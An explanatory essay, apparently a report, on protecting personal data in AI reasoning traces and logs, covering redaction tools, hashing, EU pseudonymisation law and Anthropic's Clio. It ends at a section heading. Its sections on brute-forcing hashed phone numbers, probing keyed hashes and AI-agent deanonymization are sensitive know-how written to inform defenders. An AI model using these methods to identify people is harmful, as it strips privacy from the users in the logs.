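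Preempt assumes that the model needs only the format of some details, such as names, phone numbers and card numbers. It replaces these using format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. The device can decrypt them with the key.

For ages, salaries and other numbers that affect the answer, Preempt adds random noise, using a variant of differential privacy. The probability of replacing a true value *x* with *i* is proportional to

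e<sup>−ε|*x* − *i*|/2</sup>

where ε (epsilon) controls the amount of noise, and a smaller ε means more of it. With ε = 1, Preempt is about 2.7 times as likely to leave an age of 50 unchanged as to turn it into 52, and about 148 times as likely to leave it unchanged as to turn it into 60. If a prompt contains several such numbers, they share ε between them, so each gets more noise. Some numbers also depend on each other. If Preempt knows that a prompt gives both a monthly and an annual salary, it changes the monthly one and multiplies the result by 12.

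Adding noise to numbers works well when a small change makes little difference. In tests where a model had to look up facts in a document, every answer was correct. But the device can't remove the noise because it hasn't stored the original number, so someone aged 50 who asks for a retirement plan may get one for a 52-year-old. Decryption can also go wrong, because by default Preempt decrypts every name in the reply, including names the model added. The user can prevent this by supplying the original prompt again.

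Preempt, by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, protects only details that are sensitive on their own. It does not protect information that comes from the context of a prompt, such as a user's mental health.

### PAAC: splitting the work

PAAC is designed for software agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A model in the cloud plans the task, and the device holds the real values and carries out the plan.

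Yuan and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. A small model on the device reads her request and proposes which details to hide, following a checklist that she can edit. Ordinary code then checks the proposal by restoring the hidden values and comparing the result with the original request. If the two differ, the code accepts only the values that appear in the request and adds them to a table, from which it never deletes anything.

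The cloud model receives only placeholders for the balance and the rent, writes its reasoning about them and outputs the call subtract(BALANCE, RENT). The device fills in the numbers and calculates the result, $234. The small model then summarises the result, and the device hides any private values before sending the summary back to the cloud model. The exchange continues until both models mark the task as finished or they reach ten rounds, and the device writes the final answer.

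Adding noise to the amounts could make the cloud model's answer unusable. If the model received $1,500 and $980, it might subtract them and answer $520, which the device couldn't convert into the real answer, $234. Yuan and colleagues tested a version with noise on school maths problems. It solved 62% to 70% of them, but only because it ran every calculation twice, once with the noisy numbers and once with the real ones. Without the second run, it solved at most about 3%. PAAC solved 99%. Some of that advantage came from dividing the work between two models, since a single cloud model with ordinary placeholders solved 86%.

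Hiding more information can still reduce accuracy. Yuan and colleagues say that PAAC's accuracy stays stable as the privacy rules become stricter, but their results don't consistently support this. On retail customer-service tasks, one version completed 90% without protection but 59% under the strictest rules, with 16% of the private details still reaching the cloud. A single cloud model with pattern-based redaction did much worse, completing 28% of the tasks and exposing 52% of the details.

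PAAC also depends on the device having the right tools. If PAAC hides a traveller's destination, the cloud model can't supply facts about the city, so the device needs a map or search tool to find them. The placeholders also reveal some information by design. [BALANCE] shows that the request concerns a bank balance, and [ILLNESS] would show that the user is ill.

### PAPILLON: rewriting the whole request

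In PAPILLON, a model on the user's device writes a new prompt that leaves out the private information, rather than replacing individual details. A more capable model in the cloud answers the new prompt, and the local model combines that answer with the original request.

Li and colleagues' best version used Llama 3.1 8B on the device and GPT-4o mini in the cloud, and it sent 7.5% of the private details to the cloud. The judge rated 85.5% of its replies at least as good as the original chatbot's, compared with 77% for plain redaction. But Llama alone scored 81.5% without sending anything to the cloud, so the cloud model added only four points.

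Rewriting can lose the user's request altogether. When a user asked for a paraphrase of a text message about a customer's clothes, PAPILLON asked the cloud model to paraphrase "the message" but left the message out. In another case, it turned a request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transport. Yuan and colleagues later adapted PAPILLON for agents, with a smaller local model, and found that over 85% of the private details reached the cloud. This was a much harder test than the single requests Li and colleagues had designed PAPILLON for.

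### What happens to Reyes's prompt

Suppose Reyes types this:

> I'm Dana Reyes, a baker in a small town. Please write to my employer asking for leave for dialysis. Put dana.reyes@example.com and +1 415 555 0142 at the top.

The table gives invented examples of how the server's trace might begin in each case if every tool finds what it was designed to find.

| Method | Trace on the server | Does it reveal her likely absences? |
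| --- | --- | --- |
| Model on the device | None, unless the device uploads a cleaned copy | Only if the uploaded copy includes them |
| Prompt with numbered placeholders | "The user is [NAME_1], a baker in a small town. They need leave for dialysis, usually three sessions a week..." | Yes |
| Preempt | "The user is Carol Whitman, a baker in a small town. She needs leave for dialysis, usually three sessions a week..." | Yes |
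| PAAC, with health on the checklist | "The user needs leave for [TREATMENT_1]. I should look up how often it takes place..." | Only if the device sends back the schedule |
| PAPILLON | "The user wants a formal letter requesting leave for regular medical treatment..." | Probably not |
| Server redacts the log | "The user is Dana Reyes, a baker in a small town. She needs leave for dialysis, usually three sessions a week..." | Yes |

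When the server redacts the log, the stored copy may look almost the same as the trace from a prompt with placeholders, but Reyes's name was readable on the server while the model worked. Both logs keep the quasi-identifiers that could still identify her.

A model on Reyes's device could produce the same text, but there the software can delete the sentence about her absences before uploading anything. Privacy Filter wouldn't delete it, because the sentence contains nothing from its eight categories. Reyes would need another tool that recognises health information, or she could refuse to upload the trace.

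PAAC and PAPILLON can hide the dialysis from the cloud model, but something else has to supply the facts for the letter. With PAAC, the device could search for the treatment's usual schedule, which would send the search engine the word "dialysis" but not the rest of the conversation. If the device then sent the cloud model "three sessions a week, about four hours each", the model could work out the absences and might guess the treatment too. With PAPILLON, the small local model would have to add the schedule, or Reyes would get a vaguer letter.

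## How much does redaction miss?

The table above shows traces as they would look if every tool found what its developers designed it to find. OpenAI reports that its redaction model, Privacy Filter, scored 96% on one benchmark, but outside researchers gave it 0.58 out of 1 on another. The evidence on missed details comes from documents, user prompts and online posts, not from reasoning traces.

### Two scores for one tool

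OpenAI's 96% is an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of what a tool redacts that really is personal data. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in several languages, and measured a recall of 98.04% and a precision of 94.04%. The F1 score is therefore

2 × 0.9404 × 0.9804 / (0.9404 + 0.9804) ≈ 0.96

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so recall alone is a better measure of privacy. But recall depends on what the testers count. OpenAI left out benchmark labels that had no counterpart among Privacy Filter's eight categories, so personal data outside those categories couldn't count as a miss.

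The lower score comes from *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), which uses 200 documents with sensitive items labelled by hand. About half the documents are real and half synthetic, and they include tax forms, psychotherapy notes and server logs. The median document has 108 labelled items, compared with three to seven for the median sample in three popular synthetic benchmarks, including an English dataset from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k.

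RedactionBench has two kinds of label. Mandatory items, such as passwords, need redacting in every setting. Contextual items may or may not need it, depending on who will read the document and why. The benchmark's own measure, the R-Score, is roughly

coverage of mandatory items / (number of mandatory items + penalties)

Suppose a document has four mandatory items, and a tool hides three of them completely and half of the fourth. Its coverage is 3.5. The tool also hides 60% of a contextual item, which adds a penalty of 0.4 for the part still showing, and deletes part of a harmless phrase, which adds a penalty of 1. Its score is 3.5 / (4 + 0.4 + 1), or about 0.65. The tool would get no penalty for hiding the contextual item completely or for leaving it fully visible.

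Privacy Filter may have lost some of its score by deleting too much or redacting only part of an item, so 0.58 doesn't mean that it missed 42% of the personal data. The test is also hard for much larger models, which edited the documents with file-editing tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.66, but Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 scored 0.59 and 0.56, about the same as Privacy Filter. On 48 documents that people also redacted, the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77 and Privacy Filter scored 0.64.

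Privacy Filter scored highest on academic and legal documents, at 0.78, and lowest on server logs, at 0.23. Reasoning traces are mostly prose, so the higher score is probably the better guide, but an agent's trace can quote long stretches of server output.

A third set of tests measures misses and over-redaction separately. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks. It found 82% of the personal data in synthetic medical consultations, but its F1 score was only 0.46 because only 32% of its redactions matched a labelled item. In English financial documents, 64% of its redactions matched, but it found only 49% of the personal data.

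Recall can change with the labels even on a single dataset. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), the researchers' detector found 94.9% of driving licence numbers under one set of labels and 59.8% under the dataset's original labels, on the same examples. By contrast, Privacy Filter found 99.4% of email addresses under both sets.

### Why one rule won't suit everyone

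Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to redact extracts from the documents. The participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. They redacted 47.7% of the contextual items on average, but some people redacted all of them and others hardly any. Two randomly chosen participants disagreed about a contextual item 33% of the time, compared with 18% for a mandatory one.

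No fixed rule can satisfy all the participants, because they disagree about what to hide. A tool that always hides contextual items goes against about 52% of their decisions, and one that never hides them goes against about 48%. A better detector wouldn't resolve this disagreement. When a log is kept on a server, the operator decides for everyone what to hide.

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop looking for one privacy tool to cover every use of a chatbot. They examined 11 public tools for protecting prompts, and all were meant for general use. A rule strict enough for someone summarising confidential company documents may be too slow and intrusive for someone who wants help with a casual email. But they accept that ordinary people find simple redaction easier to use than more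 adaptable methods.

The same kind of detail can also be essential to one request and irrelevant to another. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed the statements one at a time, and had a model score the replies. Removing health information raised the score slightly, by 0.19 points on that model's scale, when the user wanted a task carried out, but lowered it by 5.78 points when the user wanted a personal conversation. A rule that always deletes health information on the device would make replies much worse for some users than for others. In a stored trace, the missing information would affect whoever reads the log.

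### Twenty mentions in one trace

A long trace gives the software many chances to fail. Suppose a trace mentions personal data 20 times, and the software catches each mention with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that it catches all 20 is

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

so about a third of such traces would still contain at least one mention. In 1,000 traces, the software would remove about 19,600 of the 20,000 mentions, but the remaining 400 would be spread over roughly 330 traces.

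The calculation needs the recall for whole mentions, but OpenAI's 98.04% appears to count tokens. Software that hides five of the six tokens in a phone number gets most of the credit, although a reader might guess the rest. Long mentions such as addresses also count for more than short names. Uppala counted whole mentions and measured a recall of 84.9% on data from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k. At that rate, the software would fully clean only about 4% of traces. That estimate is probably too low, because Uppala counted a mention as missed if the redaction began or ended one character out of place. Uppala also describes this scoring method as OpenAI's own, so the 98.04% may not count tokens.

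Misses are almost certainly not independent. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and software that misses an unusual name in one sentence will often miss it in the next. At one extreme, it would catch either all 20 mentions in a trace or none, so 98% of traces would be clean and 2% would have every mention exposed. At the other, no trace would have more than one miss, so the 400 missed mentions would affect 400 traces and only 60% would be clean. If recall for whole mentions really is 98%, the share of clean traces must lie between 60% and 98%.

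When misses cluster, most users are better protected and a few are much worse off. Uppala's results suggest those few might include people who write in languages such as Persian and Ukrainian. In one collection of general texts, Privacy Filter's F1 score for people's names was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Names of public figures, which the model is supposed to leave alone, may have lowered the scores, but that wouldn't explain so large a difference between languages.

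Redaction can also miss the most sensitive details more often than others. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio found 7% of the items in the most sensitive category, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found only 2% of the details that a text only partly disclosed.

Repetition can also help. If the software recognises "Dana Reyes" once, an ordinary text search can remove every other copy, so the name remains only if the software misses it every time. The search would not catch a nickname or a misspelling.

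### Using a language model as the redactor

A general language model can also redact text, and a large one often misses less. Uppala found that GPT-4o had a recall of 95% on the medical consultations, compared with 82% for Privacy Filter. But GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so a user who wants to hide something from the operator can't use it.

Smaller models that an organisation can run itself are less reliable. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing*, planted secrets in synthetic prompts and had local models shorten each prompt and remove the secrets. A model with 7 billion parameters let through 420 of 3,250 secrets. All 420 were company secrets, such as access keys, buried in long server logs, and none were personal, such as medical data or national insurance numbers.

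On 50 of these difficult prompts, a model with 30 billion parameters did worse, leaking 117 of 215 secrets, while one with 70 billion leaked 3 of 250. But Langiu's smaller trials found no steady improvement with size, and a model with 104 billion parameters leaked secrets too.

The clean result for personal data may not be reliable. In an earlier run of 40 prompts, with different software, the same 7-billion-parameter model leaked at least one secret from every prompt, including those that contained only personal secrets. Langiu recommends running pattern rules before the language model, which should help with keys and card numbers but not with a sentence about someone's health.

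### What remains when every identifier is gone

Even if the software finds every direct identifier in Reyes's trace, her neighbours would still recognise a baker in a small town who needs dialysis. Deleting the word "dialysis" might not be enough, because the treatment schedule could still reveal that she needs it.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this kind of overlap when they removed sensitive statements in pairs. Some pairs gave the model much the same information. For example, a student probably studies, so deleting only the mention of studying hides little. The experiment supports the point only indirectly, because it measured the quality of replies, not whether anyone could recover the deleted fact.

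In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary online text that didn't state them. By 2026, researchers were using models to identify the people who wrote such text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the answers. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, usernames and other unique identifiers but leaving in details such as institutions, demographics and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

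The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn page have made little effort to hide, so most anonymous users would be harder to find. The agent also worked from a summary of everything a user had posted, which is usually much more than one trace contains. But an operator's log can hold many traces from one account, and together they may reveal as much as a posting history.

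A second experiment is closer to a reasoning log because it used conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews that its AI conducted with scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 in which the scientist discussed past research. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine right and two wrong. They had no list of true identities and checked the matches by hand, so these numbers are uncertain. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because they publish under their own names. Reyes may have almost no presence on the web, in which case a neighbour could identify Reyes but a search agent could not.

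Success in linking people's identities depends heavily on how much the two sets of information have in common. Lermen and colleagues built a second system that compares profiles in bulk. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. It linked only 2.8% of users across different Reddit film communities based on their comments.

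### The case for redacting anyway

Redaction is still useful. Someone who steals a million traces probably wants email addresses, card numbers and passwords to use or sell, and tools find fixed formats like email addresses most reliably. Removing names also helps. Identifying a million users would cost nothing if the log contained their names, but without them it would cost $1 million to $4 million to try, at $1 to $4 per attempt, and many attempts would fail.

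Redaction gives much less protection against someone who is looking for one person. An employer or a former partner would readily spend $4, and may already know enough to recognise the trace without software. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends using it alongside other protections.

Ganesh and colleagues worry that redaction gives people a false sense of safety. An operator may keep a log longer or share it more widely because it looks clean. Suppose an operator used to keep unredacted traces for 30 days and now keeps redacted ones for a year. If the software catches 98% of email addresses, an address is readable in the log for about seven days on average, instead of 30. But the software doesn't remove the sentence about Reyes's absences, which is now readable for 365 days.

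## What does hashing personal data protect?

Redaction can remove information that a monitor needs. If an operator replaces every email address in its log with [EMAIL], nobody can tell whether ten suspicious traces came from one account or from ten. Anthropic says that some attacks show up only across many requests, so its monitors need to link related requests. Hashing preserves that link by replacing each address with a code that is always the same for that address, so the operator can group a user's traces without storing the address beside them.

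The known cases in which hashing failed to protect personal data involve email addresses and customer records, not reasoning traces. They are still relevant because an operator may store the same kinds of identifiers with each trace.

### How a hash works

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a code of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, gives a code of 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, but the code for "Hello", with a capital H, is unrelated and starts with 185f8db3.

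A computer can calculate a code from an input almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate the input from the code. No two inputs are known to share a SHA-256 code, although in theory they could, so an operator who finds the same code in two traces can safely assume that it came from the same address.

Hashing also lets the operator find a person's records again. If Dana Reyes, the baker on dialysis, asks the operator to delete her data, the operator can hash her email address and search the log for the result. This works only if the operator writes the address the same way every time. "Dana.Reyes@example.com" and "dana.reyes@example.com" normally reach the same inbox but hash to unrelated codes, so software usually converts addresses to lower case before hashing them.

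### Trying every phone number

A hash gives little protection if someone can guess the input. A North American phone number has a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange code and a four-digit line number. The area and exchange codes can't start with 0 or 1, which leaves 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 possibilities for each. The total is

800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion

Someone who steals a log of hashed phone numbers can recover every North American number in it by hashing all 6.4 billion possibilities and looking for each result in the log. A single high-end graphics card can compute more than one billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so hashing them all takes less than 6.4 seconds. The true number of possibilities is also smaller, since many area codes aren't in use.

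Email addresses don't follow such a strict format, so an attacker can't count through them, but can start from lists of addresses leaked by other companies. At the same speed, a list of five billion would take five seconds. Someone looking for one person needs only one guess. If Reyes's employer obtained the log, it could hash the email address in her staff file and search the log for the code.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, discussed a case of this kind in its blog post *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). The online counselling service BetterHelp had sent Facebook health data that included hashed email addresses. According to Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024), the FTC's complaint alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would "undo the hashing", and that Facebook learned who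 was seeking counselling and used this to target advertising. A company like Facebook can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. An operator that shared a hashed log with another large technology company would run the same risk.

### Making guesses harder

A **salt** is a random value that software adds to the input before hashing it. The salt is usually stored next to the code, so a thief gets both. It prevents the thief from using a table of codes prepared in advance, but not from calculating new ones. If the whole log uses one salt, trying every phone number still takes 6.4 seconds. If every account has its own salt, the thief has to start again for each account, and a million accounts would take about 74 days on the same machine. The thief could still find Reyes in a thousandth of a second by hashing her known phone number with each of the million salts.

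A **slow hash** makes every guess take longer. Programmers mostly use slow hashes, such as bcrypt and Argon2, to store passwords. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, trying every phone number takes about 20 years on one processor, or about a week on 1,000 processors. The delay also affects the operator, who would need about a dozen processors running constantly to hash an identifier for each of 10 million traces a day. Someone who already knows Reyes's number can still check it against a code in a tenth of a second.

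A **keyed hash** mixes a secret key into the calculation. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, a law firm's commentary, calls this a stronger way to replace identifiers than an ordinary hash. The standard method is HMAC:

HMAC(*K*, *x*) = H((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *x*))

H is the hash function, *K* is the key padded to a fixed length, and *x* is the email address or phone number. The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit using XOR. The values ipad and opad are fixed and public. The software first hashes *x* with one version of the key, then hashes the result with another.

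A random 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so nobody can find it by trial and error. Without the key, a thief who has the log and Reyes's email address can't calculate her code or test whether she is in the log. But anyone who has the key, usually the operator, can repeat the phone-number attack. HMAC runs the hash function twice, so trying every number would take about 13 seconds instead of 6.4.

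People without the key may also be able to get the system to hash an address for them. Suppose an operator's software hashes the email addresses it finds in traces, and an analyst can read the hashed log but not the key. The analyst opens an ordinary account and types Reyes's email address into a prompt. If the model repeats the address in its reasoning, the software replaces it with Reyes's code, and the analyst can search the log for that code. Using a different key for each account would prevent this, but then a monitor couldn't see that two accounts had mentioned the same address.

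**Changing the key** regularly limits how much of the log anyone can link. If the operator uses a new key every month, Reyes's code in April won't match her code in May, and someone who steals the May key can't use it to test guesses about April. Once the operator deletes every copy of the April key, nobody can test those guesses.

Monitoring becomes harder because an attacker active in both months looks like two users. Deleting the key also makes it harder for Reyes to exercise her rights, since the operator can no longer use her email address to find her old traces. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* (2025) explains that, under draft European guidance, people keep their right to access pseudonymised data unless the organisation can show that it cannot identify them.

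With **tokenisation**, the software gives each user a random code, called a token, and keeps a separate table that matches tokens to addresses. Without the table, an attacker can't test a guess, because the token isn't calculated from the address. The operator can also delete Reyes's row from the table without affecting anyone else, whereas deleting a shared key breaks the link for every user. However, anyone who steals the table gets every address.

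The table compares these methods, using the speeds assumed above.

| Method | Can a thief with only the log try every phone number? | Can someone with the key or table identify users? | How long can traces be linked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary hash | Yes, in 6.4 seconds for the whole log | There is no key or table | Indefinitely |
| Public salt for each account | Yes, in 6.4 seconds per account | There is no key or table | Indefinitely |
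| Slow hash | Yes, with about 20 years of processor time | There is no key or table | Indefinitely |
| Keyed hash | No | Yes, by guessing | Until the key changes |
| Keyed hash after the key is deleted | No | No key remains | Within the period of that key |
| Random tokens | No | Yes, by looking them up | Until the token changes |

### What stable codes reveal

None of these methods hides that a group of traces came from one user, because the code is meant to show that. JD Supra's *Hashing Doesn't Mean De-Identifying*, a summary of the FTC's position, describes a hash as a "persistent identifier" that companies can use to track a person or device over time.

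Someone may be able to work out whose code it is from the pattern of use. Suppose that a log covers 100,000 users, that each of them uses the assistant on 1% of days, and that they choose those days independently. A colleague who can read the log knows three dates on which Reyes used the assistant. The expected number of other users who were active on all three is

100,000 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> = 0.1

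Usually only one code will match, and it belongs to Reyes. Real users don't choose days at random, and people who use the assistant every day would match any three dates, so the colleague might need more dates or exact times. But the colleague doesn't need the key, and once they find the code, they can read every trace with that code.

Attackers can also use frequency analysis, which compares how often each code appears with how common each possible value is. It works best on fields with few values. If an operator hashes its users' home towns with a secret key, the most frequent codes probably stand for large cities. Frequency analysis would identify users from New York more reliably than users from Reyes's small town, because thousands of small towns would have similar counts.

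Stable codes also make other details in the log more revealing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The guidelines treat everything known to relate to one person as a single record, and warn that the more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. One trace may show only that a user is a baker, but fifty traces with the same code may also mention the user's town, illness, children and car. In the EDPB's example, an app company removes direct identifiers from its users' location data but keeps each person's movements together for 24 hours. The places where a person spends the night and the working day reveal their home and work addresses.

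Changing the code more often would reduce this risk but also limit what a monitor can detect. An operator that needs to detect attacks lasting a month has to keep each user's code stable for about that long, and during that month anyone with the log can assemble the same history.

### Hashing inside a trace

In a reasoning trace, software has to find an identifier before it can hash it, so hashing misses everything that redaction misses. If the software finds all the direct identifiers, part of Reyes's trace might look like this, with shortened, invented codes:

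> The user is 7c1e, a baker in a small town. She needs leave for dialysis, which is usually three sessions a week...

The neighbours could recognise Reyes as easily with her name hashed as with it replaced by [NAME]. Hashing the quasi-identifiers too wouldn't help much. If the software used an ordinary hash for "dialysis", an attacker could hash a list of 10,000 medical terms in about ten millionths of a second and look for a match. A keyed hash would prevent that, but the treatment schedule would still suggest dialysis, and a monitor would find the trace harder to understand.

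Names are also unreliable for linking. The model might write "Dana Reyes" in one sentence and "Ms Reyes" in the next, and hashing would then give one person two unrelated codes. Two people called Dana Reyes would share a code. Email addresses and account numbers are more reliable because they are usually unique and the model is more likely to copy them exactly.

Hashing can make a missed name more harmful than it would be in a redacted log without account codes. Suppose that the operator stores 50 of Reyes's traces, each with the same account code, and that the software has a 2% chance of leaving her name in any one of them. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one trace names her is

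1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.64

One missed name can identify all 50 traces, because the account code connects them. Without that code, the name would directly identify only the trace that contains it. Misses often cluster, so the risk for most users is probably lower than 64%, but it would be higher for users whose names the software often misses.

### Is a hashed log still personal data?

The FTC says that hashing doesn't make data anonymous. DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) reports that the agency told companies not to treat hashed personal information as anonymous or describe it that way. The FTC published this on its technology blog on July 24, 2024. A blog post doesn't create new law, but the agency can act against companies that make deceptive privacy claims, and an operator that called its hashed log anonymous could be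 making one.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, distinguishes between pseudonymised and anonymous data. Pseudonymised data can be connected to a person only with additional information that the organisation keeps separately. Anonymous data doesn't relate to anyone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

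The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) lists secret keys and tables of pseudonyms as examples of additional information. It says that pseudonymised data remains personal even when a different organisation holds that information, if someone could reasonably be expected to combine it with the data. Deleting the key or table doesn't automatically make the data anonymous. The EDPB also says organisations have to consider all the data, not just the codes. Hashing Reyes's name and email address might therefore not even count as pseudonymisation, because her job, town and illness could identify her without the key.

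Some lawyers thought the EDPB had gone too far. On September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave a more flexible ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The SRB replaced their names with codes before sending the comments to an independent assessor, according to the National Law Review. The court held that such data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people, while remaining personal for the sender.

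The SRB still had to inform commenters of who would receive their comments. The court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view when the SRB collected the data and knew who the commenters were. An operator that plans to share hashed traces with outside researchers would probably have to tell its users about the sharing for the same reason, even if the researchers couldn't identify anyone.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the ruling obliged the EDPB to reconsider its 2025 position. At an EDPB event for interested organisations that December, participants asked for guidance on common situations such as entering data into another company's AI tools, according to Mondaq's *When Is Personal Not Personal?*. In early 2026 the EDPB was still working on the pseudonymisation guidelines, which it had adopted only as a draft for consultation.

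Its July 2026 draft on anonymisation takes account of the court's ruling. Whether data is anonymous now depends on who holds it and what they could realistically do. The likelihood of identifying someone has to be insignificant, though not zero. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives October 30, 2026 as the deadline for comments, so this version isn't final either.

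Under the draft, a reasoning log with ordinary hashes of phone numbers would clearly be personal data, because the EDPB says this about any dataset whose pseudonyms are easy to reverse. A log with keyed hashes would remain personal data for an operator that keeps the key. It would also be personal data for a contractor that reads it on the operator's behalf, even if the contractor never receives the key, because the EDPB bases the contractor's position on what the operator can do.

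For independent researchers, by contrast, the log could be anonymous if they decide for themselves what to study and can't identify anyone. But a contract that forbids them to identify users wouldn't be enough to make it anonymous. The EDPB says organisations should use contracts only to support technical protections. It also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, and researchers with a log full of personal histories could use an agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built.

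The researchers would also have to consider who else might get hold of the log. The EDPB's list of people who may be able to identify someone includes rogue employees, criminals, colleagues and neighbours, but an organisation doesn't have to consider all of them in every case. In one EDPB example, a research institute with strong security concludes that people who know its patients are extremely unlikely to see the data. By that reasoning, a closely guarded log might be anonymous for the institute even though Reyes's neighbours would recognise her if they read it. But the whole log counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, unless the institute handles the identifiable traces separately.

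A code can identify someone in the legal sense even if it doesn't lead to a name. The EDPB describes an advertising company that receives pseudonyms based on people's device settings. The company doesn't know their names, but it can distinguish them and show each one different adverts, so the data is personal. The same would probably apply to an outside company that monitors hashed reasoning traces and recommends which accounts the operator should suspend.

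The EU may also change the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding the court's approach to the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21, 2026 that member governments had agreed on their own version. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this version keeps the current definition but adds an article on when pseudonymised data is personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, says the change would narrow the definition and often leave user IDs outside the GDPR.

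The new article isn't law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed on its position. On Lewis Silkin's reading, the change would matter mainly to independent recipients of a hashed log, since an operator that keeps the key can still identify its users.

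## Do grouped summaries of conversations leak?

A hashed log still contains a separate record for every trace. An operator that wants to share what it has learned from its users can instead group similar conversations and release only a short description of each group. Anthropic has done this since 2024 with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Several filters remove personal data, but there is no mathematical limit on how much can still leak. Anthropic's tests found almost no private information in the descriptions. Outside researchers then built a copy of Clio and extracted the medical histories of invented patients from it.

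### How Clio builds a group

The process in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) starts with a random sample of conversations. For each one, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a fixed question, such as what the user wants done, in at most two sentences. The model has instructions to leave out names, places, contact details and other identifying information. For Dana Reyes's conversation, it might write, "The user asked for help writing to an employer about medical leave." It might also keep the word "dialysis", because the instructions don't specifically forbid medical details.

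Another program converts each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then sorts the embeddings into groups with an algorithm called *k*-means. The algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each description to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptions, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each round reduces the total

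Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>‖²

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the embedding of conversation *i* and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the centre of its group. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret, because an attacker could use them to work out how much abuse would go unnoticed before it formed a group of its own.

Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. If it only set a minimum number of conversations, one person who asked about dialysis 60 times could form a group alone.

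A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names and describes each remaining group. It reads 50 descriptions from inside the group and 50 from just outside it to find what makes the group different. It also has instructions to leave out private information. Finally, a model grades each group's description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that score below 3. A 1 means the text could single out a person, a 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it contains nothing identifying.

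According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's post announcing the tool, Claude does all the analysis and human analysts see only the finished groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off both the minimum group size and the privacy grading. Its privacy results therefore apply to its research runs, not to its safety runs. In one safety case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them.

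Anthropic hasn't documented whether Clio reads reasoning traces. Tamkin and colleagues mention the full transcript and special handling for extra data such as function calls, system prompts and metadata. Their paper appeared in December 2024, before Anthropic released a model with visible reasoning. Anthropic's account of its 2026 pilot refers only to conversations, and all the published tests used conversations. If Clio did read traces, its first step would also have to remove the model's own inferences, such as the estimate of how many days Reyes will miss.

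### Anthropic's own tests

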